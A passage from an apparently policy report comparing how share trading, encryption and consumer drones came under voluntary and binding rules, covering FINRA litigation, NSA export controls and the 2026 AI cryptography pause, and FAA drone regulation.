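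The constitutional questions went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed the suit on 23 April 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. She held that the president need not appoint FINRA's officers because it is a private body. She also held that Congress could give it power because it "is subordinate to the SEC", which can reverse its penalties and rewrite its rules. Howell said Alpine would have to take its eighth claim, that firms have a right to a jury, directly to an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Another critic quoted there, the lawyer Dochtor Kennedy, calls SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record produced by FINRA's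 own procedures.

On this reasoning, FINRA's legal survival depends on close public supervision, so a weaker SEC would endanger FINRA too. The supervision also takes time. AltsWire reports that FINRA's internal appeal panel upheld part of the findings against Alpine and expelled the firm. Alpine appealed to the SEC on 7 April 2025. The SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) shows that the parties were still arguing over deadlines that December. In June 2026, seven years after FINRA's complaint, the public docket of the appeal, the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, listed six procedural orders and no decision, and the expulsion had not taken effect.

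Meanwhile the SEC had sued Alpine over some of the same conduct, and a federal judge in Nevada ruled in the SEC's favour on 30 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alpine, Executives Liable to SEC for Client Account Handling* (2025) reports that the SEC was seeking penalties and court orders against the firm. The state therefore still had a way to punish Alpine after losing another.

The challenge over jury trials is the more serious threat to FINRA. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. Brokers now argue that FINRA's hearings have the same defect. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could discipline a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but the judges also raised doubts about the lack of a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags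 jury-trial doubts* (2026). Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* describes a Delaware suit in which a group of brokers argues that a public FINRA complaint can by itself cut a firm off from the market before the SEC or a court can review the case. If the courts required juries, FINRA could still write rules and inspect firms, but imposing fines would take longer and cost more.

### The four figures for securities trading

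| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | About 1790 |
| First voluntary rule | 1792 |
| First enforced binding rule | 1934 for exchanges, 1939 for dealers outside them |
| Coverage when the 1934 rule took effect | Perhaps 80 per cent or more of trading in shares, much less of trading in bonds |

Share trading is centuries older than the United States, so the first date marks the start of a public market in New York. The build-up took 142 years. It would be 119 years if the Kansas law of 1911 counted as the first binding rule, but that law covered only one state. The NYSE adopted formal rules even earlier, in 1817, and could enforce them by expulsion, but they bound only its own members.

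The coverage figure is a rough estimate. Exchanges handled most share trading in 1934, while dealers traded most bonds privately and came under NASD only if they chose to join. Membership has been compulsory since 1983, and coverage of trades through brokers is now close to 100 per cent.

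## Controls on knowledge that can be copied: encryption

Congress could regulate share trading long after it became popular, because investors still needed a broker to reach the exchange. Encrypting a message takes only a computer and a program, and anyone can copy a program for almost nothing. The United States already controlled exports of encryption when university researchers began studying it in the 1970s, but by 2000 it had dropped most of those controls.

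### How a government monopoly ended

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s sender and receiver needed the same key, so they had to exchange it safely beforehand, for example by courier. This was practical for armies and embassies but not for strangers doing business over a computer network. Public-key encryption gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it. RSA, the best-known system, relies on a calculation that is much easier to do than to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product if they are large enough.

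Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principle of public-key encryption in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA the next year. Until then, advanced cryptography in the United States had belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes a complaint in an internal NSA history that Diffie and Hellman's technique, which the agency considered classified, was now "out in the open". But Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, so no promise of secrecy bound them. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

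British government mathematicians discovered public-key encryption some years before Diffie and Hellman but kept it secret. The public learned of this only in December 1997, according to UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000). Secrecy kept the discovery from spreading, but it did not stop Diffie and Hellman from having the same idea.

### Asking academics to hold back

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers and warned that it might be breaking arms-export law. He gave only his home address, and the NSA's director later said Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman's two students not to speak at a conference that October. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him on stage.

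The Patent Office then imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. He faced two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents. After protests, the office lifted the order in June 1978.

Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977, went to California to ask researchers why they cared about cryptography. They told him that businesses would soon need it for their computers and that the government was not going to supply it. An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a law, or persuade academics and companies to cooperate. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The proposal had no chance in Congress, so he turned to persuasion. Unlike the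 biologists' pause of 1974, which came from the researchers themselves, this voluntary rule was a government agency's fallback.

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of nine, including the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the group worked. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it recommended a voluntary scheme in which an author would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return the paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science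 adviser, but would be free to ignore both the agency and the committee.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

### Who used the scheme, and why it faded

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency probably saw a third or more of their work. MIT already routinely sent the NSA its cryptography papers. In 1989 a spokeswoman said the NSA approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). Many universities and company laboratories took part, but some mathematicians refused.

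The scheme had little enforcement behind it. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). This threat was hard to believe because his own bill had failed.

Research funding, which had been an effective control on biologists, was another weak control on cryptographers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much academic cryptography and let the NSA comment on applications. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of two proposed projects, by Adleman and Rivest, would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The NSF continued to fund both men, but added a condition to Adleman's grant requiring him to report any results that might need classifying and to withhold them for up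 to 60 days. MIT objected and negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant.

The NSF was a reluctant enforcer, since it expected basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances". Reviewing applications could not have achieved much anyway. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used while developing RSA, because he had worded his application so generally that the agency did not notice the threat. Reviewers cannot know in advance what a mathematician will think of, whereas NIH could check a laboratory's plans for containing a bacterium before the work began.

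The weakness of the scheme became obvious in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talk Hellman had given, now worked for Xerox and had written a paper on fast encryption in software, *A Software Encryption Function* (Merkle, 1989). Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A colleague who had read a draft passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who posted it on a network that reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Gilmore's posting opened with a list of the regulations that, in his view, made the paper legal to export. Merkle disagreed with the posting but could not undo it.

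Inman recalled that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect and said it had done no lasting harm to research. The scheme probably stopped mattering without anyone abolishing it.

The two sides had also never agreed on what the danger was. The biologists in 1974 feared their own experiments, while most cryptographers thought publishing made people safer. When Hellman had tried to avoid sensitive topics, NSA staff would not tell him which ones were sensitive. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the NSA's requests to the rules NIH had imposed on biologists in 1976, and saw the requests as a loss of freedom for mathematicians.

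### Export licences and short keys

The binding rule was an American export law that predated the scheme. It treated encryption products as munitions, so anyone who wanted to export them needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. The law did not limit what Americans could use at home.

In 1992 software publishers asked the White House for quicker export approval. The resulting deal gave fast approval to mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. That June, according to *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA told a Houston reporter that it approved over 90 per cent of the export applications the State Department referred to it. The figure makes the controls look milder than they were, since companies had little reason to apply for a licence they expected to be refused. Many built a weaker version for foreign customers instead. Netscape, for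 example, offered 128-bit encryption in its American browser and 40-bit in the one it exported.

A bit is a binary digit, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

| Key length | Possible keys | What it took to find one by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 8 days on about 120 workstations and two larger computers (1995); 3.5 hours on about 250 workstations (1997) |
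| 56 bits | About 72,000 trillion | 56 hours on a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 (1998) |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10^38 | Nobody has done it |

The 1998 machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key about 10^20 years. In January 1996 seven cryptographers, including Diffie and Rivest, estimated that a hacker with a $400 chip could find a 40-bit key in five hours for about eight cents. The 40-bit limit therefore left foreign customers exposed to ordinary criminals as well as to the NSA.

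Foreign companies made stronger products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods. The count overstates how far buyers had escaped American influence. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and they could easily break many of its machines.

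### PGP and the trouble with copies

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with strong public-key methods. He was worried about a Senate bill that would have pressed makers of communications equipment to give the government access to messages. A friend put copies on American computer networks, and users abroad soon had them. The customs service investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

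US export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them, so that nobody could say it had been exported illegally.

These episodes are the best evidence that goods people can copy have no lasting point of control. Shutting an arms factory ends its supply of guns, but stopping a programmer does not prevent people from copying the software they already have. Controls on software therefore have to work on everyone who holds a copy, because one person who ignores them can supply the world. Most weapons rules can tolerate some smuggling, because a smuggled crate holds a fixed number of guns.

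Companies, however, were easier to control than copies of software. Netscape and AT&T had offices, employees and government customers, and they obeyed the rules. Few people installed PGP, which was awkward to use, and most relied on whatever encryption came with their software or telephone. For much of the 1990s, the controls therefore limited the security of ordinary foreign customers but did not stop anyone determined to get stronger encryption, including the criminals and hostile governments that worried officials most.

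The NSA had used a similar method at home, influencing the standards that companies built into their products. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard. A declassified history shows that the agency wanted the cipher's keys cut from 64 bits to 48, and that the NSA and IBM compromised on 56. But the NSA also suggested changes that strengthened the cipher against a kind of attack few outsiders knew about. In 1992 it told Abernathy that it had never tried to weaken the standard.

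### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market. American police had long been able to listen to calls with a court order, and officials worried that such telephones would prevent this. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would offer strong encryption but let the government keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

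ACM (1994), a study by an expert panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, explains the steps. Two telephones agreed on an 80-bit key for their call. The chip in each telephone encrypted that key with its own permanent key and sent the result, along with information identifying the chip, before the conversation. Police with a warrant could record the call and send the tape to the FBI, which would identify the chip and request its permanent key. Two government offices, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, each held half of the permanent key. Combining the halves produced the full key, which could decrypt the key for the call.

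Nearly every written comment the government received opposed the plan, but it adopted the standard in February 1994 as a voluntary one, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so outsiders could not examine it properly. Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that a sender could replace the identifying block with a false one that the receiving device would accept. The check on the block was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,000 passed, and a sender could find one in advance by trial and error. This method was practical for email but probably too slow for telephone calls.

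The evidence that police needed Clipper was also thin. In 1994 the FBI's director told Congress about 91 recent court orders for surveillance that police could not fully carry out. Mobile telephones accounted for 30 of these and special calling features, such as call forwarding, for 29. The panel did not list encryption among the causes. Clipper was meant to prevent a future problem, and very few people outside government bought it. Criminals were particularly unlikely to choose a telephone that was known to have a spare key.

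### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. The council's committee included Hellman and a former deputy director of the NSA, and 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. In 1996 the committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and that people could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified information. It recommended loosening export controls in steps, beginning with 56-bit products, but not abolishing them.

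At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the rules of the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to business and would use export controls on AI models in 2026. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems with spare keys. The government was trying to use access to export markets to get the spare keys it had failed to get through Clipper.

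Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein was fighting the controls in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it electronically. He sued in 1995. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and later that year that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. That September it withdrew the decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules first, so the larger panel never ruled.

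The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single government review. People who published source code freely only had to notify the government. Bernstein's case was one reason for the change. Another was that more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to free exports. In most industries the threat of a new law encourages restraint, but here officials feared a law that would have removed restraints on exports.

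### Two verdicts

The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for a while, but they did not keep it out of foreign hands as the government had wanted. By 2000 anyone with a modem could have it. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency delayed the deployment of cryptography until the mid-1990s and then began helping companies to secure their networks. Inman also recalled that foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than he had feared, but he thought this was because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. If he was right, the controls were only part of the reason.

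The other verdict is that the escape benefited the public. Online banking and shopping depend on strong encryption, and the controls held back protection for people who had done nothing wrong. Inman came to agree with much of this view. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked him whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good systems available to companies as well as to the government. The theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet had shaken him.

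The controls also did damage after they ended. In the 1990s, websites supported deliberately weak "export-grade" settings to serve foreign browsers, with RSA keys of only 512 bits. (Public keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally strong.) Many sites never removed these settings. In March 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who could intercept a connection could trick some browsers and websites into using such a key, then break it in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. The NSA's website was among those affected. Two months later another team published a similar attack that worked on about 8 per cent of the million most popular secure websites.

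The second verdict is better supported for ordinary commerce. Programmers share the blame for the 2015 flaws because they left obsolete settings switched on for fifteen years, and there is no public record of large thefts that used the flaws. The opposite harm, the loss of intelligence that the NSA would have gathered if encryption had stayed rare, is secret, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two.

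### The pause of 2026

On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026), the companies withheld their methods and said they had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

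Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had openly published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a deliberately simplified version of a common cipher. Neither endangered any system in use.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to confine later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (as cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google paused as well and that Anthropic's pause dates from October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. Reuters's sources said the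 agency was considering further restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings, but nobody has explained who would enforce them.

A first look is close to what the NSA asked of academics in 1981, and both times the agency had to ask because no law gave it the power it wanted. Its position is stronger now because AI companies need the government's goodwill, whereas a mathematician who ignored the old scheme lost nothing. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how this research proceeds, which few academic cryptographers would have said in 1981. The request also goes further, because it asks researchers to stop working, while the old scheme only asked them to show their papers.

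In 1981 the NSA hoped to slow the spread of good encryption, and researchers had good reason to resist. In 2026 the agency and the companies all want people to adopt the newer standards quickly, and the agency wants to keep secret a way to break the old ones. It needs to stay secret only until people have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take much longer, and an eavesdropper who stores encrypted messages now could still read them later.

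Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign AI companies are free to do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters's sources said that, on some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. The history of public-key encryption supports Soghoian's argument, since others discovered it independently within a few years of the British. The announcement may also help rivals, because they now know that there is something to find.

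Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but a delay of months could still be valuable. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, an attacker needs a very strong model and a lot of hardware, and few organisations have both. The government could therefore exercise control in a way it couldn't with PGP, until cheaper models can do the same work or somebody leaks the method. Vermeer, writing two years before the pause, urged caution about using the control of encryption as a guide for AI.

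### The four figures for encryption

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | 1976 |
| First voluntary rule | 1981 |
| First enforced binding rule | Before 1976, for exports; the review scheme never became binding |
| Coverage under the export rules | Nearly all encryption sold abroad by large American companies; almost none of the published knowledge |

The first date is when Diffie and Hellman's paper gave people outside governments the means to build strong public systems. The voluntary rule came five years later, so the researchers had no head start. The binding rule came first, so there is no build-up time to calculate.

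The failure of encryption controls is strong evidence that early binding rules are not enough. The law was in place before the technology left its first holders, and the NSA had expert staff and a large budget. The case is weaker evidence that the speed of a technology's spread does not matter, because encryption spread slowly until the web made it useful to millions of people in the mid-1990s, and the controls gave way within about five years of that.

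The rules' coverage is hard to express as one number because they applied to some channels and not others, and no reliable figures exist for how much encrypted traffic went through each. They covered a company that shipped a browser to France, but not a German company selling there or an American encrypting files at home.

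## Rules written for hobbyists: consumer drones

Encryption escaped control because anyone could copy it. Drones should have been easier to govern, because they are physical objects and one Chinese company makes most of those that consumers buy. Hobbyists had also followed voluntary safety rules for model aircraft for decades before camera drones went on sale, but those rules reached people through flying clubs, which most of the new buyers never joined.

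### Clubs, fields and insurance

On 9 June 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, issued *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*, a single page of voluntary advice to model flyers. The agency asked them to choose a site well away from populated areas, test a new aircraft before flying it in front of spectators, stay below 400 feet, tell the airport if they flew within three miles of it, and give way to full-size aircraft. Airplanes and Rockets, a hobby website, reproduces a similar FAA notice that a modelling magazine printed in 1972.

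The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the largest association of model flyers, had its own, more detailed safety code, and most flyers had good reason to follow it. They needed a long, clear strip of ground, and a farmer or town lending a field would want to know who would pay if an aircraft hit somebody. AMA membership came with liability insurance for flying within the code, and AMA clubs could also get cover for the field's owner. A flyer who endangered others could lose the use of the field.

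Model flying was also hard to learn. Beginners who taught themselves usually crashed, often destroying something they had spent weeks building, so many went to a club for lessons and picked up the rules there.

### A drone that flies out of the box

Smartphones made tiny motion sensors cheap. A drone with four rotors tips over unless something constantly corrects it, and a small onboard computer could now use those sensors to adjust each motor many times a second. Satellite positioning held the drone still when the pilot let go of the controls. In January 2013 DJI, a company in Shenzhen, released the Phantom, which cost less than $700, needed almost no assembly and could carry a small camera. A buyer could fly it from a garden on the first afternoon, without taking lessons, joining a club or finding a flying field.

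The AMA had fewer than 200,000 members in the mid-2010s. Spivak and Deeks (2017) report in *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* that 764,830 hobbyists had signed up to a new federal register by the spring of 2017. Even if every AMA member had registered, the association's code would have covered only about a quarter of the hobbyists on the list, and many drone owners had not registered.

The FAA expected the boom to continue. In 2016 it forecast that hobbyists would buy 1.9 million drones that year and as many as 4.3 million in 2020, while commercial sales would rise from 600,000 to 2.7 million (General Aviation News, *FAA releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast*, 2016). The commercial forecast was much too high. From 2016 to the end of 2025 owners registered about 1.07 million commercial drones, of which roughly 424,000 were still on the active register, according to FAA figures quoted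 by Unmanned Airspace. The FAA estimates that hobbyists flew 1.59 million drones in 2025, 11 per cent fewer than the year before, not counting the lightest drones, which hobbyists do not have to register.

### Counting near misses

Early in 2014 pilots began reporting drones near airports and aircraft. The yearly totals come from GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018).

| Year | Reported sightings | What happened to the rules |
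|---|---|---|
| 2014 (from February) | 233 | The FAA began approving commercial flights one operator at a time |
| 2015 | 1,218 | The FAA opened a register in December |
| 2016 | 1,840 | General rules for commercial drones took effect |
| 2017 | 2,185 | A court struck down registration for hobbyists, and Congress restored it |

Nobody knows how many of these reports involved a real danger. Small drones rarely show up on radar, investigators seldom find the drone's operator, and a pilot travelling at speed can easily mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone. FAA officials told GAO that they could not verify most reports and generally did not try, and that some of the drones may have been flying safely and legally. When pilots reported that a drone had struck their aircraft, investigators found birds, other objects or structural failures instead.

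The AMA and researchers at Bard College studied largely the same reports from 2014 and 2015 but reached very different conclusions. The AMA counted reports that used a term such as "near miss" and found about 4 per cent. Rupprecht Law's *Drone Sightings* shows that the AMA found similar shares, between 3.3 and 3.5 per cent, in later batches. The Bard researchers counted any report in which a drone came within 500 feet of an aircraft, the pilot described it as dangerously close, or the pilot took evasive action, and found about 36 per cent. The AMA's method misses cases in which a pilot swerved but did not use such a term, and the association had an interest in a low figure. The Bard count relies on pilots' visual estimates of distance.

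Publicity may also have affected the totals, since people who have read about drones near airports are more likely to report one. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (2015) recounts that the FAA released its first reports in November 2014 after requests from newspapers, and a second set in August 2015 after an employee leaked several hundred to the Washington Post. In December 2024, during a drone scare in New Jersey, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips and found about 100 worth following up.

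A few collisions have been confirmed. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, causing minor damage. Its owner was flying it from about two and a half miles away, far out of sight, and learned of the crash only when investigators contacted him. Under the 1981 advice he should have given way to full-size aircraft, but he had no reason to have read it.

### The 2012 ban on new rules

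In February 2012, a year before the Phantom appeared, Congress told the FAA to write rules for small drones but forbade it to make any new rule for model aircraft that met five conditions. The D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018) lists them:

1. The owner flew the aircraft strictly for hobby or recreation.
2. The owner followed a community-based set of safety guidelines, "within the programming of a nationwide community-based organization".
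3. The aircraft weighed no more than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms), with an exception for heavier models that such an organisation had certified.
4. It gave way to crewed aircraft and did not interfere with them.
5. The flyer gave notice before flying within five miles of an airport.

The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft.

Voluntary rules often help an industry forestall a law, but here hobbyists got Congress to write their protection into a statute. The statute recognised the clubs' code but, unlike the laws on stockbrokers, did not give the FAA power to approve the rules or require anyone to join a club. The FAA cancelled its 1981 advisory circular in October 2014, saying that the statute had superseded it, according to sUAS News' *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)* (2014). It issued a revised version in September 2015.

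In 2007 the FAA announced that anyone flying a drone for business needed its permission, but it did so in a policy notice, without the formal process for making a regulation. In 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video, and the FAA sought a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014, reasoning that the FAA had long treated model aircraft as outside its regulations and that its reading of "aircraft" would also cover a paper airplane.

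Many commercial flyers concluded that no binding rule applied to them. But that November the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a person on board. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault. The FAA could now punish reckless flying of any drone, but it had no detailed regulation on how to fly drones safely.

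### *Taylor v. Huerta*

In October 2015 the government announced that drone owners would have to register, and the system was running by 21 December. Hobbyists with a drone between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to about 25 kilograms) had to give their details and pay $5, which covered all the drones they owned. Registration could help investigators find the owner of a drone that crashed, and it gave the FAA a chance to tell new owners the rules, though it would not stop anyone from flying badly.

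John Taylor, a hobbyist in Washington, D.C., challenged the registration requirement in the federal appeals court there. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it had merely chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. In May 2017 the court rejected the argument because the rule imposed new duties, fees and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA before. The FAA also argued that registration improved safety, which was one of the 2012 act's aims. Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that the act clearly barred the rule and that the court had to apply it as written, though Congress was free to repeal the ban.

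Spivak and Deeks think the case was a little closer than that, because of the exception for dangerous flying, but agree that the court probably reached the right result. Hobbyists could request a refund of the $5 registration fee. In December 2017, seven months after the ruling, Congress restored the register in a defence bill.

The ban was narrower than it seemed from the ruling. The D.C. Circuit later explained that the ban protected only aircraft that met all five conditions, and that the registration rule had failed because it covered everyone. In August 2017 the court refused to hold the FAA in contempt for continuing to apply the rule to hobbyists outside the conditions. The FAA could always have regulated someone who flew a Phantom from a balcony and had never heard of the AMA, because that person did not meet the second condition. But it had no practical way to tell such owners apart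 from club members, who bought the same drones in the same shops, so a register that exempted club members would have been awkward to enforce.

### Commercial rules and repeal

The FAA's general rules for commercial drones took effect on 29 August 2016, four and a half years after Congress ordered them. Pilots had to pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight or twilight and generally stay below 400 feet. Companies no longer needed individual permission for ordinary flights. The rules also applied to hobbyists who did not meet the five conditions. Taylor also challenged these rules, and lost in July 2018.

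On 5 October 2018 Congress repealed the ban and set new conditions for flying as a hobby without a commercial pilot's certificate. Hobbyists now have to register, pass a free online safety test, get permission before flying near most large airports, and follow the safety guidelines of a community organisation, which has to develop them in coordination with the FAA. The clubs' code therefore kept a place in the law, but under public supervision. The test was not ready until 2021, and by 2025 people had earned more than 1.25 million certificates by passing it.

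### Remote identification

The repeal also let the FAA require hobbyists' drones to identify themselves in flight. Under the remote identification rule, a drone broadcasts a serial number, its position and its pilot's position by short-range radio, which an ordinary phone can often pick up. The FAA can match the serial number to a registered owner. Owners of older drones can attach a small module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's position.

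The FAA proposed the rule in December 2019, received more than 50,000 comments and published the final version in January 2021. Manufacturers then needed time to build the equipment into their products. Pilots were supposed to comply by September 2023, but modules were scarce, so the FAA delayed full enforcement until 16 March 2024.

An aircraft without the equipment may fly only in a recognised area, typically a club's field, so the old system remains in use where it had always worked.

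The rule has a large gap. Hobby drones under 250 grams need neither registration nor remote identification, and DJI designs its popular Mini series to weigh 249 grams. Nearly two-thirds of the drones the United States imported in 2023 were under the limit. Many were toys, but a Mini carries a good camera and can fly for miles.

Compliance is also hard to judge. In 2025 hobbyists had listed an average of 1.26 aircraft each with the FAA, but surveys suggest they each flew about three that were heavy enough for the rule to cover. The difference does not prove that people are breaking the rule, because an owner can move one module between several older drones.

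### The manufacturer's no-fly zones

DJI could control flights in a way that neither the FAA nor the AMA could. In 2013 it voluntarily added geofencing, software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted places, such as airports and prisons. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, and one approaching from outside slowed down and hovered at the edge. If a drone got in anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not make it climb. Some users could apply to DJI to unlock a zone.

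After a DJI Phantom crashed in the grounds of the White House in January 2015, DJI blocked its drones from flying in the Washington area, which required only a change to its software and map. One estimate gives DJI 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, so its blocks could reach people who belonged to no club and had never read an FAA notice. Although the number of pilots was growing fast, almost no company other than DJI had to act.

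Some owners bought software that removed the blocks, and a drone that had not connected to the internet before take-off could miss a newly declared restriction. On 9 January 2025 a DJI Mini hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and damaged the aircraft's wing. The FAA had closed the airspace, and DJI was still using its blocks in the United States.

Four days later DJI removed the blocks. Its American apps now show the FAA's own map, and pilots who enter a former no-fly zone get a warning they can ignore. DJI (2025) explained that geofencing dated from a time when drone rules were sparse, that pilots bear the final responsibility for their flights, and that remote identification had made enforcement much easier. The company had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. The FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing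 from drone manufacturers", so nothing obliged DJI to keep the blocks or its competitors to add them.

DJI's argument has some force. A private company was deciding where people could fly, and its map did not always match the law, so it could block a pilot who had official permission. But remote identification helps the authorities find a pilot after a flight, whereas a hard block prevents the flight. A warning probably stops most people who don't know the rules, but not those who know them and fly anyway. Hobby drones under 250 grams now have neither hard blocks nor a remote identification requirement.

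Nobody has measured whether DJI's change increased intrusions. According to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, the agency receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. These reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, and the New Jersey scare inflated the numbers just before the change.

### Limits on foreign-made drones

The federal government has since put strong pressure on manufacturers, but for national security reasons rather than air safety. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, so new models cannot get authorisation. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the FCC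 soon exempted drones cleared by the Pentagon and products with enough American content, and later toys. Companies could still import and sell models that already had authorisation.

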